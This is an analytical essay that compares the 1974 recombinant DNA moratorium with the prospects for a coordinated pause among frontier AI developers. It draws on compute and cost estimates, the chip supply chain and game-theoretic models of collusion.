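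For almost a year, no other plasmid was known to work for this purpose. When news spread that bacteria could copy frog genes, requests for pSC101 began to reach Cohen's laboratory, and Hogness was the first to receive it. Cohen described the terms in a memorandum of August 27, 1974, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974). Each recipient had to agree:

- not to use the plasmid to put DNA from cancer-causing viruses, or from viruses that cause human disease, into bacteria;
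- not to use it to create combinations of antibiotic resistance that were not known to exist in nature;
- not to pass it on to anyone outside the recipient's laboratory.

The first two conditions anticipated much of the Berg letter, although Cohen acknowledged that they were somewhat less strict. For instance, they did not mention toxins and, unlike the letter, did not cover all animal viruses. The third condition mattered just as much, because otherwise the first recipient could have supplied everyone else without requiring the first two.

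Cohen knew of no one who had broken the agreement, even though he had no way to enforce it once the plasmid left his hands. He pointed out that this restraint came before the "very substantial peer group pressures" that followed the letter. He and the colleague he was writing to knew of a very few scientists who might have been willing to do hazardous experiments. Two people could hardly have known the likely offenders in a field of thousands.

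Cohen had a reason to present scientists favorably in his memorandum. He wrote it because he feared that newspaper coverage would lead outsiders to impose strict rules, and he wanted his colleague to tell people in England how responsible scientists had already been. His assurance is also weak because he qualified it with "so far as I know" and had no means of checking. Still, a scientist who seriously violated the pause would have had difficulty benefiting from the work. Academic scientists earn credit by publishing, and a published paper would have revealed which plasmid they had used and what they had put into it.

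Cohen's control over a scarce material did not depend on the community being small, since a sole supplier can set terms for a hundred laboratories as well as for five. He was also already losing that control. During the second half of 1974, researchers in several places described other plasmids and viruses that could carry foreign genes. The moratorium continued to hold as these alternatives appeared, so Cohen's conditions cannot fully explain its success.

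### Other reasons to comply

Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought important to Asilomar's success. The size of the field is the tenth, and Grace's only source for it is a brief remark by Martin Rees. Most of the factors concern the conference or the rules that followed it, and some of them began too late to explain why scientists observed the moratorium from July 1974 to February 1975.

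| Possible cause | When it began to operate | Could it explain the moratorium? |
|---|---|---|
| Small size of the field | Before the letter | Yes |
| Peer pressure | Before the letter, and more strongly after it | Yes |
| Prestige of the organizers | With the letter | Yes |
| Narrow and short request | With the letter | Yes |
| Fear of outside regulation | By August 1974 at the latest | In part |
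| Funders' support | July 1974, but enforcement came later | In part |
| Fear of legal liability | Last evening of the conference | No |

The lawyers' session that frightened the participants into agreement took place on February 26, 1975, one day before the moratorium ended. Berg told Grace that the speakers "put the fear of God" into people who had been ready to carry on regardless. This is good evidence about why the conference produced rules, but it can't explain why the pause held for the previous seven months.

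Concern about funding may have encouraged scientists to comply with the moratorium, even though nobody threatened to withdraw a grant. Grace stresses that compliance was universal without any enforcement, and the NIH made the rules a condition of its grants only after the conference. But scientists had reason to expect the NIH to support the moratorium. On July 18, 1974, the day Berg presented the letter at a press conference, the NIH's director, Robert Stone, promised prompt action on the letter's recommendations. A biologist who defied the moratorium that autumn would have been defying the agency likely to fund their salary the next year.

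Some scientists also feared regulation early on, as Cohen's worries in August show, though it was then only a possibility. Serious attempts to pass federal laws came after the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, and all of them failed.

The organizers' prestige probably mattered more. Krimsky wrote that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and Baltimore and Berg would win theirs in 1975 and 1980. The National Academy of Sciences endorsed the letter, which appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own *Proceedings*. Even so, Baltimore was not sure that such a small, if distinguished, group could bring about a moratorium, because nobody had tried it before. Prestige is also hard to separate from size, because eleven people could include so much of the field's leadership only in a field with few leaders.

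Peer pressure may also have helped the pause hold. Peterson observes that in most sciences a discussion of hazards would have led colleagues to urge care but not to propose a halt. Once the halt began, a molecular biologist could expect to encounter the scientists who had called for it at conferences, in journals and on grant review panels. Boyer later called the Asilomar conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said it was the first time he had seen scientists afraid to speak their minds about a scientific question. Some who kept to the moratorium may have privately disagreed with it.

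Politics outside the laboratory also made scientists more receptive to a pause, and would have done so in a field of any size. Many of them had argued over the use of science in the Vietnam War, and the atomic bomb was still within living memory. Mertz, who had come to Stanford from the activist campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave up her experiment because she did not want to be responsible for even a tiny chance of disaster. Brenner recalled that the Watergate scandal had made everyone worry about seeming to have something to hide.

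### A request designed for acceptance

The best alternative explanation to the community's small size is that the Berg committee deliberately asked for very little. Baltimore said the members expected scientists to accept a pause on the first two types of experiment "without a lot of deep thinking". The case against joining animal DNA to plasmids was vaguer and more convoluted, and the committee feared that a strong demand there would make the whole letter harder to accept. Some members opposed any moratorium because they regarded free inquiry as an absolute right.

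As a result, much of the most exciting work could continue, which made the pause much easier to keep. In late 1974, midway through the moratorium, Hogness and his colleagues reported that they had copied fruit-fly genes in bacteria and used the technique to map sequences on the fly's chromosomes. In November, Davis and his colleagues reported that bacterial viruses could carry foreign DNA too. Both men had signed the Berg letter, and their work complied with it.

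Scientists who worked on tumor viruses made a real sacrifice. Watson remembered being depressed because he could not tell whether he would have to wait six months or several years. His laboratory was delayed about two years, though the NIH's rules caused most of that delay, not the moratorium.

Many scientists also could not dismiss their own doubts about safety. Berg told Grace that most committee members, if asked for their true feelings, would have said that the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". That uncertainty may be ideal for a short pause, since people who are sure the work is safe see no reason to stop, while those sure it is dangerous would want more than a few months. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues readily saw the hazards in other people's experiments but overlooked those in their own.

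Forty years later, Berg and Baltimore both emphasized Asilomar's restriction to scientific questions when they explained its success to Grace. Berg added that mixing new research with the discussion of risk kept people's attention, and that having about 15 journalists there kept the meeting from looking secret. The journalists could join the debates as long as they published nothing until the meeting ended.

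Both men doubted that the method would work for subjects such as embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about religion and ethics more than about safety. They did not object that the later fields had too many scientists. They may have overlooked size, though, because organizers are likely to remember the choices they made, and they did not choose how large their field was.

### Companies, and two broken rules

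If the pause held because the community was small, compliance should have weakened as recombinant DNA spread beyond it. At first, compliance seemed to strengthen instead. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and critics expected companies to ignore them. But Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, and Berg said that companies conformed more closely than almost any academic center.

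Berg thought companies had practical reasons to follow the safety rules. Their factories and laboratories were in the middle of towns, and neighbors who learned that a company was flouting the rules might have picketed it or forced it to close. Companies could also afford secure buildings, while universities had to make do with modest changes to old ones. Baltimore also mentioned the threat of bad publicity, along with respect for the experts who gave the advice. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, confirms part of this in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the committee for review, even though this raised awkward questions about how to protect their commercial secrets.

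These accounts suggest that companies could comply without belonging to the original circle. They don't prove that every company behaved perfectly, because Baltimore and Berg had helped create the system they were praising. The companies also had some ties to the circle. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, and Berg's department ran a program that taught industrial scientists the technique. Berg estimated that most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood it for the first five or ten years, so few could have gone beyond what the rules allowed.

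The best-known breach of the late 1970s took place at the University of California, San Francisco, Boyer's own university and a center of the old community. In 1977 a team there was competing with a group at Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin. The team used a new plasmid, developed in Boyer's laboratory, before the NIH had certified it for such work. *Science* made the violation public that September. The researchers said that they had destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with an approved plasmid. No harm followed, and the breach was partly a matter of timing, since the NIH certified the plasmid a few months later. But it happened even though the people involved knew the rules, knew one another and depended on NIH money.

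In a graver case in 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorization to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. An NIH committee found that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. Fredrickson, the NIH director, imposed penalties that Walters calls rather harsh. They affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for the next three years.

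The penalties worked only because Cline needed the NIH. A funder can control only the researchers who depend on its money, whatever the size of the field. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) reports that even institutions with NIH funding seldom faced any punishment for poor local oversight.

### The gene-edited births of 2018

The gene-edited births in China came from a much larger field. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, had declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to create a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

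Baltimore, who also chaired the Hong Kong meeting where He Jiankui defended the work, called it a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. Baltimore had helped lead both appeals, four decades apart, with the support of prestigious colleagues each time. Nobody is known to have defied the 1974 request, but in 2018 one researcher with access to a fertility clinic was enough to defeat the later one.

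A little arithmetic shows why numbers might matter. Suppose that each laboratory able to do a forbidden experiment has the same small chance, p, of doing it in any given month, and that laboratories decide independently. With n laboratories and a pause of t months, the chance that nobody breaks the pause is:

chance that the pause holds = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the results are:

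| Laboratories | Pause of 7 months | Pause of 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 70% |
| 100 | 50% | 3% |

In this simple model, having ten times as many laboratories lowers the chance that a pause holds by as much as making the pause ten times longer. A small field is therefore more likely to keep a pause, even if its members are no more virtuous than anyone else. But a short pause is also more likely to hold, and the biologists of 1974 had both a small field and a short pause. The model also unrealistically assumes that laboratories act independently. Colleagues can talk a hesitant scientist out of an experiment, as Berg's did in 1971, and one open breach can encourage others.

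The two appeals differed in other ways the model leaves out. The Berg committee offered a meeting date and a likely route back to work, while the 2015 summit set conditions that might not be met for decades. The first person to edit a baby could also expect worldwide fame, whereas a scientist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have gained a few months on rivals. The scientist who first edited babies also worked in a country where no American funder could punish him. The National Research Council had reported in 2007 that speakers at its meetings considered the life sciences "nearly borderless", and that rules followed only in the United States would be meaningless. Any of these differences might have made the second appeal fail, even in a small field.

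Some of the foreign scientists who knew of He's plan objected to it. But nobody in 2018 was in Cohen's position, able to withhold something He needed, and there was no funder whose disapproval would have ended the project. By then CRISPR materials were cheap and widely available.

### How much one success can prove

The evidence that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium comes mainly from its organizers. Grace cites later articles by Berg, one of them written with Singer. Berg and Singer were well placed to hear of violations in the West, but they could not have known what the Soviet weapons program was doing. There was probably no significant breach in the open scientific community, but it is less certain that there was none elsewhere.

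Even if every scientist complied with the 1974 moratorium, that would not show whether the field's small size was the reason. Suppose one historian believes that small fields keep such pauses 90 percent of the time and large fields only 30 percent, while another believes that a pause this narrow and short would hold 90 percent of the time in a field of any size. Both would have given the moratorium a 90 percent chance of success, so its success does not favor either theory. Distinguishing between them would require evidence from a large field that attempted an equally modest pause.

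Grace cautions that Asilomar adds "only one data point" to questions about how well social pressure enforces burdensome rules, and describes the study's judgments about complex situations as subjective and based on scattered information. MIRI, which published the study, warned that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions. The case is also unusual in ways unrelated to the community's size. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) credit its success to researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments, their concern for public health and their openness to other disciplines, the media and the public. They describe this openness as "thus far never replicated". If they are right, smallness cannot have been sufficient, because many small scientific fields have existed since 1975.

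The evidence is stronger on how the moratorium began than on why it lasted. With so few people involved, Berg could get the leading practitioners to sign a single letter, and Cohen could set terms for nearly everyone who wanted to use the method. Neither could probably have happened in a field with hundreds of active laboratories. Once the request was public, people may have complied simply because the pause was short and they gave up little by waiting. A better test of size would be a small, well-connected group whose members had much to lose by holding back. The 1977 race for the insulin gene came close to such a test. Only a few teams were competing for a major result, and one of the leading teams broke the rules.

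## How many organizations can train a frontier model?

Probably fewer than a dozen laboratories had copied foreign genes in bacteria when the 1974 moratorium began. The number of organizations that can train a frontier model may be smaller than that or several times larger, depending on whether one counts only the developers that have done it or everyone who owns enough chips to try.

| What one counts | How many | Date |
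|---|---|---|
| Developers at the very top of independent rankings | 2 | November 2026 |
| Developers within six months of the top | At least 5, perhaps 8 | December 3, 2026 |
| Developers that have used 10^25 operations to train a model | At least 12 | Mid-2025 |
| Owners of enough chips to use 10^26 operations in three months | At least 6, probably dozens | End of 2025 |

### Two leaders and the developers behind them

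Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines their results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an index. Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models when the index was revised on October 27, 2026, with a top score of 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's best model came next at 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. In November, Anthropic's newest model took first place with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and a new OpenAI model took second.

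Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, uses a different method from Artificial Analysis to rank models but puts the same two companies at the top. In September, Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 166 to 164 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*), while Artificial Analysis had them in the opposite order, so it is uncertain which company leads.

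The group just behind them changes quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored above 50 on the version of the index then in use. Six weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported six such developers. The newcomers were Moonshot, Meta, the Chinese company Z.ai, and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Google was not among the six, and on September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it seventh, behind all of them. By late October Google was third. It had released a new model, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests, which may explain some of the rise.

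Counting the developers within six months of the top requires converting scores into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this by finding the first day any publicly available proprietary model had reached a given score. By this measure, Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's was 177. Raschka measured only open-weight models, but Google's best model outscored Moonshot's in October, so Google was probably closer to the top than Moonshot. These three and the two leaders make five developers within six months. Meta, SpaceXAI and Z.ai all ranked above Google in early September, and if their latest models have kept up, the number is eight.

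Amazon is barely in the six-month group. It released its model, Ergo, on December 1, with a score that Anthropic had first reached on June 9. Unless it releases a better model, Amazon will drop out of the group on December 9.

These rankings cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. So the leaders could be further ahead than they look, and a developer that kept its best models private would not appear in the count.

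### Compute thresholds and chip owners

Regulators need a test they can apply before anyone has ranked a model, and some have chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, from 12 developers: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

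Many of the compute figures behind this list are rough. Epoch AI multiplied a model's parameters by its training data when the developer had disclosed both. Otherwise, it often estimated compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute was known. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold, so the count of twelve is a minimum. It is also old, dating from a year and a half before the rankings above.

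The list is also a poor guide to which labs lead. It omits Moonshot, which had the third-best model in the world by July 2026, and includes Inflection and Aramco, neither of which was among the seven leading labs in September.

Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI labeled the Claude estimate speculative. It gave no estimate for several large models from OpenAI and Google. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Developers now disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether the 2026 projection came true. Anthropic says that most of the models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

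That makes 10^26 operations a generous allowance for a frontier training run, and one can work out how many chips it would take. The usual unit is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose that a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

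Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of this, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Everyone else owned the rest, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, which is in principle enough for about 180 such runs at the same time.

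Nobody has published a list of owners with at least 32,000 H100-equivalents. The five large companies and SpaceX certainly qualify. Dozens of others probably do too, though some will be using their chips for other work or have them spread across sites, and a training run needs chips with fast connections between them. By this count, possible entrants outnumber the frontier labs several times over, as they did in gene splicing in 1974.

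The largest owners are also not the same organizations as the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing each of five labs actually used at the end of 2025, drawing on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own studies of data centers:

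| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Each of these labs had at least 17 times as many chips as the hypothetical training run requires. It is not obvious why a lab would pay for a million chips if 32,000 are enough.

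### The price of a run and the price of a lab

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost around $140 million at 2025 rental prices, or $180 million after the 30 percent rise that Epoch AI reported in May 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, when its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents. That comes to a little under $2 per chip-hour, and a run of this size takes about 69 million chip-hours. These estimates cover only the final run, not failed attempts, data or salaries. They are consistent with what Anthropic has revealed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model that apparently cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

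In the year it released that model, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
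| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, and their figures come from the documents they had to file. Anthropic's figures are less certain because Epoch AI took them from press reports. It added the expected loss to revenue to get total spending, and inferred the cost of serving users from a reported profit margin.

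Frontier labs spend most of their research money on experiments rather than on training the models that customers eventually use. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other research, not final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other labs. Researchers test changes on small models, scale up the ones that work, and abandon a great many. An outsider who knew exactly what to do could skip nearly all of this work, which accounts for most of the high cost of being a frontier lab.

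Getting close to the frontier also takes less money than leading it. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent on research computing at an annual rate of about $370 million, one eleventh of Anthropic's. A year later, a Z.ai model scored 51 when Anthropic's best scored 60. Z.ai had probably raised its spending by then, but is unlikely to have come near Anthropic's.

Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold each year. It paid nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The final run in the example above would cost less than 2 percent of that quarter's total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

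A newcomer would also have to wait for electrical power, and money can shorten the wait but not eliminate it. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and had roughly tripled its capacity in each of the two previous years. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. A newcomer can avoid the construction cost by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but the big cloud companies have many customers waiting.

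Developers spend less on staff than on computing. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff accounted for 15 and 23 percent of spending, and computing for around 60 percent. But skilled people are scarce. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and personally brought soup to some of them to recruit them. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents for its lab by the end of that year, but did not produce a model scoring above 50 until July 2026. Google had even more computing and took longer.

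This helps explain why two companies lead. They have customers, and the revenue persuades investors to pay for the next expansion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Few organizations can borrow on that scale for a product that may be out of date within months.

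### The companies that supply the chips

Further back in the supply chain the numbers get smaller still. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the main steps:

- Design. Nvidia's chips provide over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own.
- Fabrication. Nearly all of these companies send their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips mostly in Taiwan. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC, and it accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.
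- Memory. Each chip needs a fast type of memory that comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In late 2025 this was perhaps the tightest limit on production.
- Lithography. To print the smallest features on silicon, manufacturers use machines that work with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and one machine weighs 165 tons.

The finished chips go into data centers, most of which belong to the five large owners.

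Gene splicing had no equivalent of TSMC or ASML. The closest was Cohen's plasmid, but other researchers found substitutes for it in less than a year. TSMC and ASML will be much harder to replace. A biologist could also have broken the moratorium at an ordinary lab bench without anyone outside the room knowing, whereas a large AI data center is easy to see and uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI worked out the size of OpenAI's computing fleet largely from its power consumption.

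A few suppliers could therefore help verify that developers are showing restraint. Chip designers and TSMC know roughly how many chips they have made and who bought them. Cloud companies know how much computing each tenant uses, and could in principle tell whether thousands of chips are working together on one job for weeks. Monitoring by cloud companies would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, because they rent their computing. It would be less useful for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own most of the computing they use and would have to let inspectors in.

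Chip suppliers can also limit how fast computing capacity grows. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that rate is steady, companies bought about 60 percent of all existing capacity within the past year. Stopping deliveries would therefore affect companies soon, but they could keep using the chips they already have. A leading chip remains in use for frontier training for about four years after its release.

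The larger difficulty is that counting chips does not show what the chips are used for. A secret training run on 32,000 H100-equivalents would have occupied less than 2 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. About half of that capacity was serving users, so a lab could break a promise to pause with hardly any change in its electricity use. Training also looks more like ordinary use than it once did, because developers now have models generate huge numbers of answers and then reward the good ones. Catching a small violation would require records from inside the data centers, which developers would be reluctant to hand over.

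Governments also do not always know where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Even the low figure is enough for nine training runs of the size described above.

Suppliers would also need a reason to help. Cohen gave his plasmid away and lost nothing by attaching conditions. Nvidia and TSMC make money by selling as many chips as they can, and have shown no sign of wanting to police their customers. A government could compel them, but the result would no longer be the self-restraint people admire in the biologists. Outsiders could probably detect a large and rapid expansion of a lab's computing, which is more than anyone could have done in 1974, but they could not yet detect an individual forbidden training run.

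### New techniques and expensive ones

The community of 1974 was small because its technique was new, and nothing could have made the field small again once other laboratories had learned it. Frontier labs are few mainly because training a frontier model is expensive, so their number can rise and fall repeatedly. It rose in the summer of 2026, when four companies with money or good methods passed a score that only two had reached before. In the other direction, SpaceX agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, a second-rank lab, still builds models, but for now it has leased much of its computing to Anthropic, which is in the first rank.

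Whether the group is growing depends on whether the standard for a frontier model stays fixed. At any fixed level, the number of developers should rise, because the computation that chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, the $140 million run should cost about $35 million in five years, even without better algorithms.

The standard for the very top, however, keeps rising as the leaders improve their models. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two labs at a time have held first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and spending grows three- or fourfold a year, much faster than chip prices fall. The group could become even smaller. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and expand by a third more each year than everyone else. They would hold about 80 percent within five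 years.

But the leaders cannot keep this up indefinitely. Investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the top labs use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, unless AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. Epoch AI expects them to reach that point within a few years. Their rivals would then have a better chance of catching up.

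Today's barrier of expense also partly resembles the 1974 barrier of novelty. If labs spend most of their research money on finding out what works, then much of what keeps the group small is knowledge, as it was in 1974. Knowledge spreads when researchers change employers or publish papers, and when competitors study a finished product. The know-how barrier could therefore disappear within months, while the need for chips and electricity may remain a barrier for years. This may be why Moonshot and Z.ai came so close to the frontier with far fewer resources.

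A pause would make the problem worse. The two leading companies stay ahead only by continuing to improve their models, and if they stopped, others would catch up. Given the gaps in December 2026, Moonshot would catch up in about three months and Amazon in about six, assuming they could keep up their pace without newer models from the leaders to learn from. The biologists' pause lasted seven months, and at least five developers would have to agree to keep the frontier from advancing for that long.

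## Does having only a few rivals make restraint easier?

Economists have long studied whether a few rivals can hold back together, mainly to learn when companies will fix prices. Members of a cartel keep prices high by selling less than they could. Each earns more if they all do this, but any one member would earn even more by quietly undercutting the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a similar collective action problem among the frontier labs.

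A small group has real advantages here, but most of them depend on rivals being able to punish a cheat afterwards.

### The chance that nobody breaks ranks

The arithmetic that applies to laboratories under a moratorium applies to any group. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a pause to the end, the chance that all of them keep it is:

| Parties | Chance that all keep the pause |
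|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.57 |
| 140 | Less than 0.001 |

The 95 percent figure is illustrative, but the group sizes come from the two cases. At least five developers were within six months of the frontier in December 2026, eleven scientists signed the Berg letter, and about 140 people other than journalists attended the Asilomar conference.

If 140 scientists had each been able to break the moratorium, and each had independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, it would almost certainly have failed. A group that size would do as well as five parties with those odds only if each member were 99.8 percent reliable. If only a dozen or so laboratories were ready to do the experiments, the chance of success would have been about half, but many more could have learned the method within months, and none of them is known to have broken the pause. Wide compliance therefore needed something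 besides low numbers, most likely shared norms. Norms make each person more reliable and also make people's decisions depend on one another. If everyone followed the same lead, 140 people would act as a single party, and the chance of success would stay at 95 percent.

A group's norms can matter more than its size, even when the group is small. If five rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping a pause, all five would keep it only about a third of the time, whereas 140 colleagues with a 99.5 percent chance each would all keep it about half the time.

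### Shares of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member who contributes to a common goal bears the full burden of the contribution but receives only a share of the benefit. That share is usually smaller in a larger group, so large groups tend to contribute too little unless someone compels or rewards their members. Olson called a group "privileged" if one member would gain enough to bear the whole burden alone, as can happen in a very small group.

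The frontier labs, though few, don't seem to be a privileged group, meaning one in which at least one member would benefit enough from a pause to undertake it alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. A leading lab that paused alone would therefore give up its lead for very little added safety.

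Olson also saw a drawback to having few firms in a market. A firm that stays outside a cartel profits from the others' restraint, so the members need nearly every firm to join, and the last holdout can demand a lot in return for agreeing. Any one of five AI labs could be in that position.

A group's ability to restrain itself depends on more than its size. Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities avoid exhausting shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Small groups did better, but so did groups with clear boundaries, the means to monitor their members, and penalties that grew with the offense. There are few frontier labs, but which labs count as frontier changes every few months, and they have no agreed penalties.

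### When the threat of a price war is enough

The best-known formal result about the number of rivals comes from a model of repeated price competition. In the model, *n* identical firms sell the same product and set their prices again in every period, and customers buy from whichever firm is cheapest. If all the firms keep the price high, each gets 1/*n* of the largest possible profit per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then retaliate with a permanent price war, and no firm makes a profit again.

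Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm values future income. Economists measure this with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that will arrive next period. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents. An income of one dollar per period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − discount factor), or ten dollars to this firm.

Cooperating is therefore worth 1/*n* of the profit multiplied by that sum, while cheating is worth the whole profit once. Cooperation is at least as good when

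(1/*n*) ÷ (1 − discount factor) ≥ 1

which rearranges to

discount factor ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of 0.5, but five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. As the group grows, each firm's share of the cooperative profit shrinks while the profit from cheating stays the same, so firms must value future profits more to keep cooperating.

A "period" in this model is the time it takes the other firms to notice cheating and respond, so slow detection has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a firm values a dollar a year from now at 80 cents. If its rivals need a month to notice and respond, its discount factor per period is about 0.98, which is high enough to sustain restraint among dozens of firms. If they need two years, it is 0.64, which is high enough for two firms but not for three.

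George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats collusion mainly as a problem of detecting cheats. Cartel members often cheat by offering secret discounts, which the others must infer from customers they unexpectedly lose. If there are only two sellers, a firm that loses business knows who took it, but with many sellers the losses are spread so thinly that they look like bad luck. Stigler thought cheating was easiest to catch when buyers open sealed bids in public and identify every bidder's price. Nothing comparable exists for training runs, which a lab can hide among its other computing.

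### When one defection wins for good

The argument depends entirely on the threat of retaliation. Cheating is unattractive because a company that cheats must keep competing with rivals who can punish it. Some people in the AI industry expect that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system could use it to improve its own research so quickly that nobody would ever catch up. If they are right, rivals may never get the chance to retaliate.

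In the model, if a firm that cheats keeps the whole profit forever, cheating and cooperating both produce an income that never ends, so patience affects them equally and drops out of the comparison. The firm then compares all of the profit with the 1/*n* share it gets by cooperating. Cheating yields more at any discount factor, so cooperation fails even between two firms that care about the distant future as much as the present.

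Certainty of a permanent win is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that cheating has some chance, *q*, of winning for good, and otherwise leads to the usual price war. The condition for cooperation becomes

discount factor × (1 − *q*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

A firm with almost unlimited patience can ignore the one-period gain from cheating. It compares a guaranteed share of 1/*n* with a probability *q* of getting everything, so it cooperates as long as *q* is at most 1/*n*.

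| Firms | Lowest discount factor if cheating never wins for good | Highest chance of a permanent win that very patient firms can resist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% |

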